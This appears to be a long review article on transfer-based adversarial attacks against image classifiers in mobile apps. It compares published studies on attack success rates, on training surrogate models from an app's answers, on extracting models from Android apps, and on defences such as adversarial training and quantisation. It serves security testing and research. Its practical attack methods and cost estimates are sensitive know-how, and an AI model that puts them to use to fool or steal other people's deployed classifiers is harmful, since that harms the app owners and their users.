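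Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, tested this explanation on DI and four later attacks that also transform the picture. They measured how much each transformation changed the surrogate's highest score. The average change was 0.23 for DI and 0.0017 for TI, which shifts the picture sideways or up and down. It was even smaller for two others and slightly negative for Admix, which blends in part of another picture. DI also transferred best and Admix worst, but the size of the change is only a rough guide to how well an attack transfers, because TI transferred nearly as well as DI with a change less than a hundredth as large.

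The explanation for momentum is less complete, because momentum doesn't prevent overfitting altogether. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks transfer best within about ten steps, and that further steps can make transfer worse. Most of the other attacks need about 50 steps, so a ten-step comparison like the one in the table favours momentum. In Zhao and colleagues' main test, which gave most slower attacks 50 steps, MI-FGSM beat the basic iterated attack on a VGG network by only 5.4 points, compared with 21.4 points in the table. The two tests also differ in other ways, including the exact models.

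### Fair and unfair comparisons

Zhao and colleagues compared 23 attacks published from 2018 to 2023. They used 5,000 ImageNet pictures that four convolutional networks all classified correctly. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and the surrogate in the main test was ResNet-50. The targets included four undefended models and 11 defences, one of them a commercial web service.

Earlier studies of transferred attacks had two flaws. Researchers often left out older attacks of the same kind as their own, or tested competing attacks with unequal settings. They also compared attacks only by how often they transferred, assuming that attacks with the same limit on pixel changes were equally hard to see.

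Settings such as the number of resized or otherwise transformed copies an attack uses can change which attack looks stronger. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, VT, which adds random noise to the picture before calculating gradients, used 20 copies and fooled a ResNet-50 target 68.62% of the time. DI fooled it 65.38% of the time with one copy, so VT looked like an improvement. When Zhao and colleagues gave DI 20 copies as well, its rate rose to 76.46%.

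In the main test, all five attacks of this kind used five copies. DI, the oldest, had the highest success rate on all four undefended targets, ranging from 99.1% on VGG-19 to 36.9% on ViT. On Inception-v3, DI reached 69.8%, VT came second with 67.1%, and Admix came last with 53.4%. But VT did better than DI, 19.1% to 16.1%, against DiffPure, a defence that tries to remove adversarial changes with an image generator.

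Wang, Ge and colleagues covered more than a hundred attacks and found the same habits in newer papers. For example, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9% over 13 models, less than the 52.7% averaged by the older VMI-FGSM, a momentum form of VT. Some papers on attacks that transform the picture compared them only with attacks that adjust the gradient, which are often weaker. Wang, Ge and colleagues also ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks need, since many recent attacks do better because they calculate gradients for many copies of the picture. Results also depend on the surrogate's version, because a popular software library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones.

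The two studies disagree about Admix. In the benchmark it beats DI on VGG-16 by 79.9% to 71.0%, while Zhao and colleagues rank it far below DI. A likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues used the same number of copies for each attack. The benchmark paper gives such settings only in its accompanying code. The benchmark used momentum for both attacks, which may also have affected the order.

Attacks have continued to improve. The best transformation attack in the benchmark, OPS, fooled VGG-16 98.8% of the time and ViT 90.6%, compared with 71.0% and 27.5% for DI. OPS combines several transformations with random changes to the picture and accumulates gradients over many of the resulting versions. This takes more computing but no extra queries to the app, so it is usually worthwhile for someone testing an app by hand.

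A tester can also attack several surrogates at once by looking for a change that raises the loss on all of them. When Wang, Ge and colleagues used four convolutional networks instead of ResNet-50 alone, the success rate of the momentum attack rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin, another vision transformer.

A surrogate can be a poor classifier and still produce adversarial examples that transfer well. Zhao and colleagues tested an attack called IAA, which adjusts the internal workings of ResNet-50 to improve transfer. The adjustment cut the network's accuracy on unaltered test pictures from 100% to 34.9%, but it raised the rate at which its adversarial examples fooled DenseNet-121 from 79.6% to 99.5%.

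Targeted attacks carry over much less easily. MI-FGSM's success rate stayed below 3% in Zhao and colleagues' targeted tests. In the 2026 benchmark, L2T, an attack that learns which transformations to use, reached 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT after 300 steps. It reached 2.9% or less against four of the five defences, so its success on undefended models is a poor predictor of its success on defended ones.

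### Equal budgets can look different

Attacks with the same limit on how far they can change each pixel value can differ in how many values they change by the full amount. Zhao and colleagues compared the altered pictures using five standard measures of image quality, including PSNR, which depends on the average squared change. With a limit of 16 brightness steps, the PSNR values correspond to a typical change of about 10 steps for the basic iterated attack and for DI, but between 14 and 15 steps for MI-FGSM. DI therefore transferred better than the basic attack with almost no increase in average change, while the momentum in MI-FGSM pushed many more values close to the limit.

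Some of the attacks that transferred best were also the easiest to see. They use a generator, a separate network that learns to produce harmful changes for any picture. One of them, CDA, fooled ViT 82.1% of the time, but it added such a distinctive pattern that ViT labelled almost all the altered pictures "harp".

To check the measures against human judgement, Zhao and colleagues asked ten graduate students to compare 3,000 pairs of altered pictures and say which had the higher visual quality or whether the two were similar. Pictures from the generator attacks did worst in these comparisons. The pairs came from only ten original photographs, and the students already knew about adversarial examples, so the study can't show how many ordinary app users would notice a change. But it supports the finding that two attacks with the same ε may differ greatly in visibility, which means a higher success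 rate may only reflect a more conspicuous change.

### When the surrogate and target share less

In most of these experiments, the surrogate and target models were both trained on ImageNet and had the same 1,000 categories. An outsider attacking an app would rarely have that advantage. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) examines 18 earlier attacks, including I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and DI. Nearly all the evaluations used surrogates and targets with overlapping training data and labels, even though the researchers who ran them described the targets as unknown.

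To measure the effect, they searched online services such as Flickr and Google for the names of ImageNet categories and collected about two million pictures. For the categories they used, they removed irrelevant pictures by hand, about a quarter of the total. They trained surrogates on two, 14 or 24 categories from this collection, then trained a generator to fool those surrogates. The targets were the ordinary ImageNet models ResNet-50, VGG-13 and MobileNet-V2. For comparison, they repeated the attack with surrogates trained on the targets' training data and all 1,000 categories.

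The results are average drops in the targets' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Surrogates used together | Shared data, 1,000 categories | New data, 24 categories | New data, 14 categories | New data, 2 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 57.80 | 53.89 | 40.33 | 33.63 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 67.50 | 57.13 | 54.71 | not reported |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 71.93 | 58.11 | 61.02 | not reported |

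With 24 categories, removing the shared data reduced the attack's effect by about 4 to 14 points, close to the 3 to 19 points that Mamede and colleagues found for deepfake detectors that didn't share training data. With only two categories, the effect fell by 24 points for the first group of surrogates. The attack still did considerable damage in every case, so it can transfer without shared data, although shared data inflated the earlier results.

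The experiment can't fully separate the two causes, because going from 1,000 categories to 24 also changed the training data. The new collection also isn't entirely independent of ImageNet, since it came from searches for ImageNet's category names. The figures are drops in accuracy, which differ from attack success rates. If a target classified 90% of the pictures correctly before the attack, a 58-point drop would mean that at least 64% of those correct answers had become wrong.

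Jalwana and colleagues also attacked their own models using ImageNet models as surrogates. Accuracy fell by an average of 31.05 points for models with two categories, 37.97 for those with 14 and 49.91 for those with 25. They conclude that models with fewer categories are more robust. That would matter for an app that only sorts fruit into fresh and rotten, but the comparison partly favors such models. A two-category model that picks at random still gets about half the pictures right, so its accuracy has less room to fall unless the attack pushes it below chance.

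### Adversarially trained targets

Adversarial training affects transfer much more than any difference between attacks does. In Zhao and colleagues' test, one adversarially trained model misclassified 22.2% of the pictures without an attack, 22.1% after the basic iterated attack, and 22.9% after DI. Nearly all the attacks' apparent successes were ordinary errors, because the researchers had selected pictures that four other models, but not necessarily this one, classified correctly.

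In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested transferred attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They made the adversarial examples on an ordinary network and counted an attack as successful if it changed the target's answer. LGV, an attack that uses many slightly different versions of one surrogate, succeeded on 90.11% of pictures against an ordinary ResNet-50. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50 it succeeded on 2.92%, and none of the nine other purely transferred attacks did better. Against four larger models with more elaborate adversarial training, no transferred attack succeeded on more than 1.14% of pictures.

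These low rates do not mean that the targets are safe. AutoAttack, with direct access to the adversarially trained ResNet-50, succeeded on 43.84% of pictures, about 15 times as often as LGV. The ranking of defended models can also change with the type of attack. A target that combined a robust model with an ordinary one came second in a public ranking based on direct attacks, but several transferred attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with much simpler defences. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model was vulnerable because it resembled the surrogate.

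An adversarially trained surrogate helps against robust targets. Switching from an ordinary surrogate to a robust one raised the success rate of the Ghost attack, which randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections, from 0.53% to 8.16% on a robust Swin-L model. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the same switch lowered the rate from 49.36% to 17.95%. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 pictures and found that those of robust targets pointed in directions more similar to those of robust surrogates. A tester who doesn't know how an app's model was trained should therefore try at least one surrogate of each kind and report the success rates separately.

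### The same model on a phone

*Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms* (Eslami Abyane and Hemmati, 2021) tested whether converting a trained model to run on a phone stops adversarial examples from working on its own. The study used MobileNetV2, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, each in a version for Google's TensorFlow Lite and a version for PyTorch Mobile, a similar system from Facebook.

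The researchers randomly chose 3,000 ImageNet pictures that all the models classified correctly on a computer. On the computer, they attacked each model with FGSM, its iterated version and the Boundary attack, a query-based method that looks for a change just large enough to alter the label. For the first two, they set ε to 0.005, a little over one brightness step if the scale runs from 0 to 1. They saved the results as PNG files and gave them to the matching model on an HTC U11 phone. The surrogate was almost a perfect copy of the target, which is close to a best case for transfer.

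Attack success rates were usually about the same on the phone as on the computer, and neither phone system was consistently more robust. For FGSM on TensorFlow Lite, the success rates were 77% for MobileNetV2, 74.27% for ResNet50 and 55.8% for InceptionV3.

Quantising the models reduced the attacks' success rate in every case. The median reduction was 3.55 percentage points for FGSM, 2.43 for the iterated version and 23.77 for the Boundary attack. Boundary examples lie just past the decision boundary, closer to it than examples from the other two attacks, so a slight shift in the boundary can make the model classify them correctly again.

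Eslami Abyane and Hemmati describe quantisation as a low-overhead defence. But ordinary gradient attacks lost only two to four points, which is too little to justify much confidence in the defence, especially since they made the examples on the unquantised models and didn't adapt them. The result supports using an unquantised surrogate when an app is likely to contain a quantised copy of the same model, but it doesn't show how often shipped apps do.

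### Conditions that differ in a shipped app

A tester usually can't find out which pictures the developer trained on, whether the developer started from a public model, or whether the training included adversarial examples. Each of these can change the success rate of transferred attacks by several percentage points, and adversarial training can reduce it from about 90% to 3%. Two apps with the same network design may therefore give very different results, so no laboratory rate can serve as an estimate for a particular app.

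The app's categories may also be unknown and may differ from the surrogate's. ImageNet has many separate dog breeds, while an app might label them all "dog". An attack that changes the surrogate's label from one breed to another would then leave the app's label correct. Mismatched categories also require a different way of scoring attacks. For Google Cloud Vision, whose labels differ from ImageNet's, Zhao and colleagues counted any change in the top label as a success.

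Finally, laboratory programs usually give the altered picture to the target at the size the model expects, without the resizing and compression that can weaken an attack on an app. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested how JPEG compression affected four query-based attacks that caused pictures of cats to be labeled "dog". Only 1.33% to 18.67% of the adversarial examples kept nearly all their effect, depending on the attack, and the coarser patterns survived best. Transferred examples may survive more often, because query-based attacks can stop as soon as the label changes, while transferred attacks usually continue for a fixed number of steps. Testing this would require sending the pictures through the app's own processing.

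## Tests that train a surrogate on the app's own answers

Laboratory researchers can pick a surrogate that resembles the target because they know how both models work. Someone testing an app rarely knows that much, but may be able to collect the app's answers to thousands of pictures and train a surrogate to give the same answers. If the surrogate learns where the app switches from one label to another, attacks made on it should work on the app more often. Researchers had already trained surrogates this way, but few had done so for apps when Cao and colleagues tried it on ten Android apps in 2021.

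### From answers to a success rate

Cao and colleagues collected pictures to suit each app, ran them through the app's model and recorded the highest-scoring label for each picture. They then shuffled the pictures, kept a fifth for the test and trained a surrogate on the rest to match the app's labels, going through the training pictures 30 times.

The researchers used the surrogate to alter the pictures in the last fifth that the app had classified correctly, gave the altered pictures to the app and calculated the attack success rate, Q/T. For the app that tells fresh fruit from rotten, they had 13,600 pictures, which left about 2,720 for the test. The app classified 2,657 of those correctly before they were altered, so its baseline error rate was about 2%.

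Before attacking, a tester can check how well the surrogate has learned. With f for the surrogate, g for the app's model and y for the correct label,

accuracy = share of test pictures with f(x) = y

fidelity = share of test pictures with f(x) = g(x)

Fidelity is how often a surrogate gives the same answer as the app, and accuracy is how often its answer is correct, so copying the app's mistakes raises fidelity but lowers accuracy. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) measured both for 180 kinds of surrogate, each trained on the answers of three different targets. The surrogates copied the targets' correct answers much better than their errors, so an accurate classifier is easier to copy than a poor one. The researchers also reviewed earlier work, and in every paper that compared training on scores with training on labels alone, scores produced better surrogates.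 A tester who can record an app's scores should therefore do so.

### The type of surrogate

Cao and colleagues trained 16 surrogates from four network families on the fruit app's answers. They attacked each with MI-FGSM, the momentum attack. The table gives the attack success rates on the app as percentages.

| Surrogate family | Networks | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks | 4 | 23.97 | 29.4 | 32.86 |
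| ResNets | 5 | 33.68 | 35.28 | 37.79 |
| DenseNets | 3 | 36.88 | 37.82 | 38.92 |
| VGGs | 4 | 47.42 | 51.44 | 56.57 |

With 2,657 pictures, chance accounts for about two points in either direction, so the VGGs' lead on this app is too large to be due to chance. Cao and colleagues think the VGGs lead because their greater complexity lets them fit the app more closely. VGGs have three to four times as many weights as ResNets and DenseNets, and 20 to 30 times as many as the small networks.

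The differences within each family fit this explanation poorly. All five ResNets came within about four points of one another, although ResNet-152 has about five times as many weights as ResNet-18. The VGGs differed by nine points, yet VGG-19 has less than a tenth more weights than VGG-11. The VGGs may have copied the app better, or changes calculated on a VGG may carry over better. Fidelity figures for each surrogate would help settle this, but the paper has none. Zhao and colleagues showed that even a poor classifier can be an excellent surrogate.

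Oliynyk and colleagues advise matching the surrogate to the complexity of the pictures instead of looking for the most complex network. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) report a result that supports this advice in *Breaking TinyML*, where they trained surrogates on the answers of classifiers that run on microcontrollers, the small chips inside devices such as smart doorbells. On pictures in ten categories, a MobileNet surrogate gave the same answer as the target 83.8% of the time, and the much larger ResNet-50 did so 82.7% of the time. A tester has good reason to include a VGG among the surrogates, but no good reason to assume that a bigger network will work better.

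### The number of training pictures

To study the effect of more training data, Cao and colleagues used a flower-identification app, one of the ten in their study, and a public set of about 3,600 flower pictures. They trained the surrogate, VGG-11, on growing shares of the set and always tested on the same fifth. With 367 training pictures, the attack success rate was 28.28%. It rose quickly with more pictures and then levelled off. The surrogate's accuracy was 19.59% before any training on the flowers, about what random guessing would give with five kinds of flower. It reached 86.02% with 687 pictures and changed little after that.

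Cao and colleagues conclude that extra pictures add little once the surrogate's accuracy reaches 85% to 90%. A laboratory experiment in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) suggests that accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop collecting answers. The experiment attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Raising the number of answers from 10,000 to 200,000 increased the surrogate's accuracy only from 84.22% to 87.8% but increased the attack success rate from 68.79% to 99.32%. The flower set, with fewer than 3,000 training pictures, was far too small to show such a rise.

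Rates in this field may also not be comparable with Q/T. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of research on copying models, defines transferability as the share of examples made to fool the surrogate that also fool the target. This definition may leave out examples that failed to fool the surrogate.

The early gains help anyone who has to collect answers by hand. At 20 seconds a picture, collecting 687 answers takes just under four hours, while the roughly 10,900 training pictures for the fruit app would take about 60 hours. An app with hundreds of categories would need many more pictures than one with five.

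Oliynyk and colleagues found that surrogates did better when their training pictures were more complex than the target's, and generally worse when they were simpler. Testers with simpler pictures also tended to overestimate how well they had copied the target. Tidy studio photographs from a web search may therefore be a poor choice for copying an app trained on photographs of gardens.

### The attack and its budget

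Cao and colleagues next used a VGG-11 surrogate to run seven attacks on the fruit app, raising ε from 4/255 to 20/255 in steps of 4/255. R-FGSM and FFGSM are versions of FGSM that start with a random step, and TPGD is a version of PGD that uses a different measure of error.

| Attack | Success at ε = 4/255 (%) | Success at ε = 20/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 23.22 | 48.74 |
| R-FGSM | 1.96 | 48.85 |
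| FFGSM | 22.28 | 51.79 |
| TPGD | 21.11 | 40.72 |
| BIM | 34.36 | 62.93 |
| PGD | 34.40 | about 63 |
| MI-FGSM | 34.25 | 71.47 |

Momentum gave MI-FGSM no advantage over BIM and PGD at the smallest budget, but MI-FGSM led them by more than eight points at the largest. Cao and colleagues also found its changes easier to see there. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that momentum pushes more pixel values close to the limit, so part of the lead may come from a larger average change.

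The 1.96% for R-FGSM is probably due more to the attack's settings than to the app's resistance. R-FGSM uses part of its budget for a random step and the rest for a calculated one. If the random step stays the same size while the budget shrinks, little or nothing remains for the calculated step.

Cao and colleagues recommend an ε between 8/255 and 16/255 for most attacks. Below that range, success fell quickly, and from 16/255 upwards they judged that people could notice the changes. They made that judgment by inspecting altered pictures themselves, without a panel of viewers. They also ran no random-noise control, which would have been most useful at 20/255.

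### Results for ten apps

In the final test, Cao and colleagues attacked every app with a VGG-11 surrogate, MI-FGSM and ε = 12/255. The apps identify fruit, flowers, plants, skin cancer, road conditions, Pokémon characters, products, actors and scenes, and one is a general classifier with ImageNet's categories. The attack success rate ranged from 34.98% to 91.10%, with a mean of 66.60%. They do not generalize this average to other apps.

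They compared their results with an earlier attack by Huang, Hu and Chen, which uses a public model similar to the one in the app. The paper gives two figures for the improvement, 27.63% in the abstract and 36.79% in the results. The trained surrogates did better on eight of the ten apps, by 8.27% to 50.03%, and 36.79% seems to be the average for those eight. The lower figure fits an average over all ten. If both are differences in percentage points, the trained surrogates must have done about 9 points worse on the other two apps:

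(8 × 36.79 − 2 × 9.01) / 10 = 27.63

This calculation reconciles the two numbers, though Cao and colleagues do not give it. The 27.63-point figure is the fairer summary because it includes the apps on which the new method did worse than the earlier attack. It also implies that the earlier attack succeeded about 39% of the time on average.

The third attack in the comparison, the blind attack, used a ready-made surrogate. It worked on only five apps, those for flowers, plants, Pokémon characters, skin cancer and scenes. The trained surrogate was at least 2.6 times as successful on these apps, so the blind attack can't have fooled any of them more than about 35% of the time.

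The blind attack failed on five apps, including the general classifier. That failure is surprising because adversarial examples made on one ready-made ImageNet model often fool another in the laboratory. Cao and colleagues don't specify which ready-made model they used for each app or what they counted as a failure. The blind attack may therefore have been weaker than necessary, which would exaggerate the advantage of the trained surrogates.

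### What the app's answers add

The comparison with the blind attack doesn't isolate the benefit of the app's answers, because the trained surrogate has also learned from thousands of pictures of the right kind, which the blind surrogate hasn't.

The fruit dataset already had labels, and the app appears to have agreed with them on about 98% of the test pictures. A surrogate trained on those labels would have learned almost the same thing without any answers from the app, and its attacks might have worked about as well. Cao and colleagues didn't test such a surrogate, which would have been a valuable control because any customer with a suitable public dataset could train one. The app's answers are likely to matter more if the app makes many mistakes or has unusual categories, or if no labelled dataset exists.

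The 98% agreement could also mean that the app's developer trained the model on the same public dataset. If so, the shared data probably raised the success rate, and the result is weaker evidence about apps whose developers used private photographs.

### Settings, labels and access

Cao and colleagues chose the surrogate family and the budget from tests on the fruit app, and compared different numbers of training pictures on the flower app. Both apps are also among the final ten apps, with the same datasets. The earlier comparisons showed the same trends on other apps. Choosing settings on the same pictures that produce the final result tends to make the success rate too high.

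Luck probably explains little of the final 66.60% rate. On the fruit app, the 16 surrogates averaged about 38% and the best reached 56.57%. A gap that wide is mostly a real difference between surrogates. But the final rate applies to a tester who could try many attacks on apps beforehand. Just comparing surrogates and attacks required about 135,000 answers from the fruit app. A cleaner design would tune the attack on some apps and report results only for others.

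Cao and colleagues also don't make clear what counts as a correct answer. When they explain adversarial examples, they define the true label as the model's own answer. They can't have used this definition for the fruit app, because the app would then have been right on all 2,720 test pictures, and it was right on 2,657. They probably used the dataset's labels instead.

The pictures for the plant and actor apps came without labels, so the test may also have used each app's own answers as labels. The total would then include pictures that the app had misclassified before the attack. An app's confidence score is often low for such pictures, so a small change may alter the answer more easily and raise the attack's success rate.

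To collect the labels, Cao and colleagues had to change the app's code, which an ordinary customer can't do. Huang and colleagues consider access to a running model practical for attackers who use their own modified device, but a stronger assumption when the target is another person's phone. The method also fails if code obfuscation keeps testers from finding where the app calls the model. In that case, Cao and colleagues say, only the blind attack remains.

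This limitation matters more because all ten apps came from the study by Huang, Hu and Chen, whose attack needs information about the model's structure and weights. Outsiders could therefore read these apps' models, and a tester could have attacked them directly. The test therefore can't show how well the method works on protected apps, where testers need it most. Cao and colleagues cite a finding that 59% of apps with deep learning protect their models in some way.

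Cao and colleagues also fed the altered pictures straight to the model, without passing them through a camera, and had already converted the originals to the size and number format the model expects. The success rates therefore apply to the models inside the apps under conditions that favour the attack. A customer who points a phone at a printed picture could get a very different result.

### Similar tests since 2021

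Later research on apps has added little to these numbers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list only two papers that train surrogates on an app's answers: the 2021 study and its journal version, *Cheating your apps* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2024), for which they quote the same success rate of 66.60%. The July 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues also describes a study by Deng and colleagues, who built training sets from the behaviour of Android apps. Neither review includes a study of this kind from 2025 or 2026.

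The closest recent test, by Huckelberry and colleagues, was on microcontrollers. They gave 50,000 pictures to each of two quantised classifiers and recorded only the labels. One sorts CIFAR-10 pictures into ten categories, and the other decides whether a person is in view. They then attacked 1,000 test pictures with ε = 8/255. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0% on the first classifier but only from 86.1% to 73.4% on the second. Of the pictures each classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, at least 55% were misclassified afterwards on the first and at least 15% on the second.

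Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that the person detector is harder to fool because it has only two categories. With only one boundary to cross, an attack has to change the picture more, and the surrogate learns less from each yes-or-no answer. The fruit app gives some reason to doubt this explanation. It also has few possible answers, yet plain FGSM fooled it 23.22% of the time with half the budget used on the person detector, which FGSM fooled 15% of the time. The person detector may also have been harder to fool because its surrogates were poor classifiers, with an accuracy of about 70% to 72%, compared with 85.6% for the target.

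Quantising the classifier made little difference to how well the attacks worked. The surrogates were not quantised, but the best attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 47.3 points on the quantised classifier and by 44.6 points on an unquantised version. Attacks also transferred well from one precision to the other on the phone models that Eslami Abyane and Hemmati tested.

These conditions favoured the attack. Huckelberry and colleagues trained the surrogates on pictures from the targets' training data, and they sent the pictures to the chip, bypassing its camera. App testers would seldom have the training data, and customers would have neither advantage.

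Huckelberry and colleagues estimate that collecting the 50,000 answers takes between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the chip, while the faster version of the Square Attack, a query-based attack that needs the target's scores, would take between 9.3 and 67.8 hours. In an earlier study, two query-based attacks that use only labels lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 further, to 6.5% and 13.0%, but with changes more than twice as large. They also need thousands of answers for each picture. At 2,000 answers a picture, 50,000 would be enough for only 25 pictures, while a trained surrogate can be used to attack any number of new pictures without querying the target again.

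A tester who can automate a phone app could collect answers just as quickly. Google measured 24 milliseconds per picture on a Pixel 6, and at that rate 50,000 answers take 20 minutes. A customer who needs 20 seconds to submit each picture by hand would take almost 280 hours.

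## Surveys of models extracted from apps

A low transferred rate can mean either that an app's model is robust or that the surrogate was a poor match. Researchers who extract the model from the app can tell which by also attacking it directly. Since 2021, several groups have collected models from thousands of apps and attacked some of them. Their results indicate how much a transferred attack misses, which is useful even to testers who will never see an app's weights.

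### Which models researchers could extract

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, searched 62,583 apps they had collected from Google Play and other app stores between May 2020 and October 2021. They found 960 models in 568 apps, but only 245 were distinct because many apps contained the same file. Of these, 177 had no protection and ran on common software such as TensorFlow Lite (TFLite). Another 60 used common software, but their developers had encrypted or otherwise protected them. The other eight ran on closed software with an unpublished file format.

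The eight closed models account for 238 of the 960 copies, mainly because many apps use models from two suppliers, SenseTime and Megvii. Among distinct models, 72% had no protection, compared with 58% of copies. A tester who picks an app at random is therefore more likely to find a protected model than one who picks at random from the list of distinct models.

Encryption and obfuscation made extraction much harder for Deng and colleagues, who extracted models from 241 of 246 unprotected apps but only 13 of 70 protected ones. They obtained 27 of the 60 distinct protected models. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier study by Sun and colleagues, who found no protection in 41% of apps with machine learning and could still extract 66% of the protected models. The extraction rate evidently depends on the researchers' tools and on which apps they examine.

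Developers encrypted the model file in 23 apps, and four apps fetched the model from a server while running. Sixteen models existed only as program code, and 20 used custom operations that standard software can't run. In 47 apps, all with closed-source software, only licensed users could run the model, and the researchers couldn't get any output from 35 of these. These protections hardly affect a tester who uses the app as a customer, because the app still has to classify customers' pictures.

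Deng and colleagues reported seven problems to app vendors. One app stored the key to its encrypted model as plain text, and another kept an unencrypted copy beside the encrypted one. One vendor confirmed a problem, and later versions of four other apps fixed theirs. All seven reports concerned poor protection or exposed data, so the replies don't show how vendors respond to evidence that altered pictures fool their apps.

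### Finding pictures for hundreds of models

Collecting suitable pictures by hand for 245 models would take too long, so Deng and colleagues wrote software to do it. About half of the 960 models came with a file of category names. For the others, the software searched the code that handles the model's output for them. It then collected pictures matching the names from public datasets and image searches. If it found no names, it used random starting pictures.

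Because both the names and the pictures can be wrong, the software ran the pictures through the model and kept those whose highest score was above 0.7. It grouped these pictures by the position of their highest score in the model's list of scores, then counted the search names in each group. If one name accounted for more than 80% of a group, it became the label for that position. For example, suppose 50 pictures score above 0.7 in the third position. If 45 of them (90%) came from a search for "rose", the third position gets the label "rose". If only 30 did, it gets no label.

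This check relies on the model's own outputs, so it can hide the model's mistakes. If a model confidently assigns images of tulips to the position meant for roses, the software labels that position "tulip" and counts the mistake as correct.

For each category, the researchers sampled 50 pictures and attacked them with ε = 16/255. They used whichever of nine untargeted attacks, six white-box and three black-box, their access to each model allowed. A model counted as defeated if any one attack succeeded on 80% of the sampled pictures, so the success rates are percentages of models.

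### Transferred attacks compared with other attacks

Deng and colleagues report that standard attacks could directly defeat only 16 of the 245 models (6.53%). After the software worked out the models' inputs and outputs, the attacks could defeat 116 (47.35%). The lower figure is a poor measure of robustness because only 21 models could run without this preparation, and the attacks defeated 16 of those.

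The table shows how many models each kind of attack defeated. NES and Boundary are query-based attacks. NES uses the model's scores to estimate how to change the image to cause an error, while Boundary needs only the model's labels.

| Researchers' access | Models | Best white-box attack | NES | Boundary | Transferred attack | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, ready to run | 21 | 16 | 9 | 8 | not tried | 16 |
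| Unprotected, inputs worked out first | 156 | 66 | 22 | 12 | not tried | 80 |
| Protected, extracted | 27 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Protected, answers only | 33 | not possible | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Closed software, answers only | 8 | not possible | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Transferred attacks defeated 12 of the 68 models the researchers tried them on, or 18%. The 41 models that gave only answers are the most relevant to an outside tester. Transferred attacks defeated seven of these, while the three black-box methods together defeated 13, so a tester who relied on transfer would have missed about half of the models that black-box attacks defeated. Among the 33 protected models in this group, Boundary alone defeated all nine that any method defeated.

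Of the 27 protected models that the researchers extracted, transferred attacks defeated five and the best white-box attack defeated six. The researchers tried both kinds of attack on no other models in the survey, and these numbers are too small to establish that transferred attacks are nearly as effective. The researchers also say that they couldn't calculate gradients for TFLite models and had to adapt their attack software to them, so some of the "white-box" results may not come from fully direct attacks.

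The count for transfer is low partly because of the 80% threshold. The average rate in Cao and colleagues' test of ten apps was 66.60%, which would miss it. The surrogate may also have been unsuitable. Deng and colleagues used ResNet-152, a large network, but 84 of the 245 models were MobileNets and the average model file was 4.35 MB. In Cao and colleagues' test on the fruit app, attacks made with the ResNets transferred much less well than those made with the VGGs.

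A case study with a different surrogate gave a much better result. The researchers trained a MobileNet on 50,000 outputs from a dash-cam app that recognises traffic lights, then made ten targeted adversarial examples. Eight had the intended effect on the app's model. With only ten images, the 95% interval for the success rate is 49% to 94%, but even 49% is high for a targeted transferred attack.

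Other features of the survey may have raised the number of defeats. Deng and colleagues don't describe removing pictures that a model already got wrong, and the models' accuracy on the test pictures was mostly between about 65% and 90%. For example, a model might misclassify 30% of its pictures without an attack, and an attack might fool it on 75% of the rest. If the first 30% stay wrong, the model misclassifies 82.5% of all the pictures and counts as defeated, although the attack's 75% success rate is below the threshold. The researchers also didn't run a random-noise control, which is needed with a budget as large as 16/255.

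The 47.35% figure (116 of 245 models) probably underestimates the share of image models that a direct attack can defeat. Deng and colleagues say they attacked only image models, but the 245 seem to include models for sound and text. About 70% of the 960 copies handle images. If the share is the same among distinct models, about 172 of the 245 handle images, and the 116 defeated models would be 67% of those.

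A smaller experiment in the same paper supports this suspicion. The researchers attacked 20 randomly chosen app models with ε = 0.03, about half the budget of the main survey. The C&W attack, a slow white-box method that searches for a very small harmful change, succeeded on 99.2% of pictures on average. With an average that high, the attack must have succeeded on at least 84% of pictures for every model, so all 20 would count as defeated. In the main survey, C&W defeated only 80 of the 177 unprotected models, despite the larger budget. Many of the others probably survived because the attack didn't suit them or couldn't run properly, rather than because they were robust.

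The researchers found no evidence that any app had a defence against adversarial examples, then tested defences on the same 20 models. Three white-box attacks succeeded 93.0% of the time on average. Two forms of adversarial training cut this to 60.5% and 50.4%, while JPEG compression cut it only to 83.8%. An app that compresses its pictures may therefore still be easy to fool, at least for an attacker with direct access to its model.

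### Quantised models in apps

Deng and colleagues could load 587 model copies outside their apps, and 238 of these (about 41%) were quantised, most of them to 8-bit integers. To measure the effect of quantisation, they made quantised versions of 20 unquantised app models and attacked both versions of each with six white-box methods. Attack success rates were generally 5 to 10 percentage points lower on the quantised versions at ε = 0.02, or about five brightness steps.

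They attribute the difference to gradient masking, which means that the gradient no longer shows an attack which changes would do harm. Rounding makes a model's scores move in small jumps and stay flat in between. On the flat parts, the gradient contains little useful information, even if a harmful change exists nearby. In that case quantisation hinders the attack without making the model much more robust. The C&W attack lost only 1 to 2 points, which fits this explanation.

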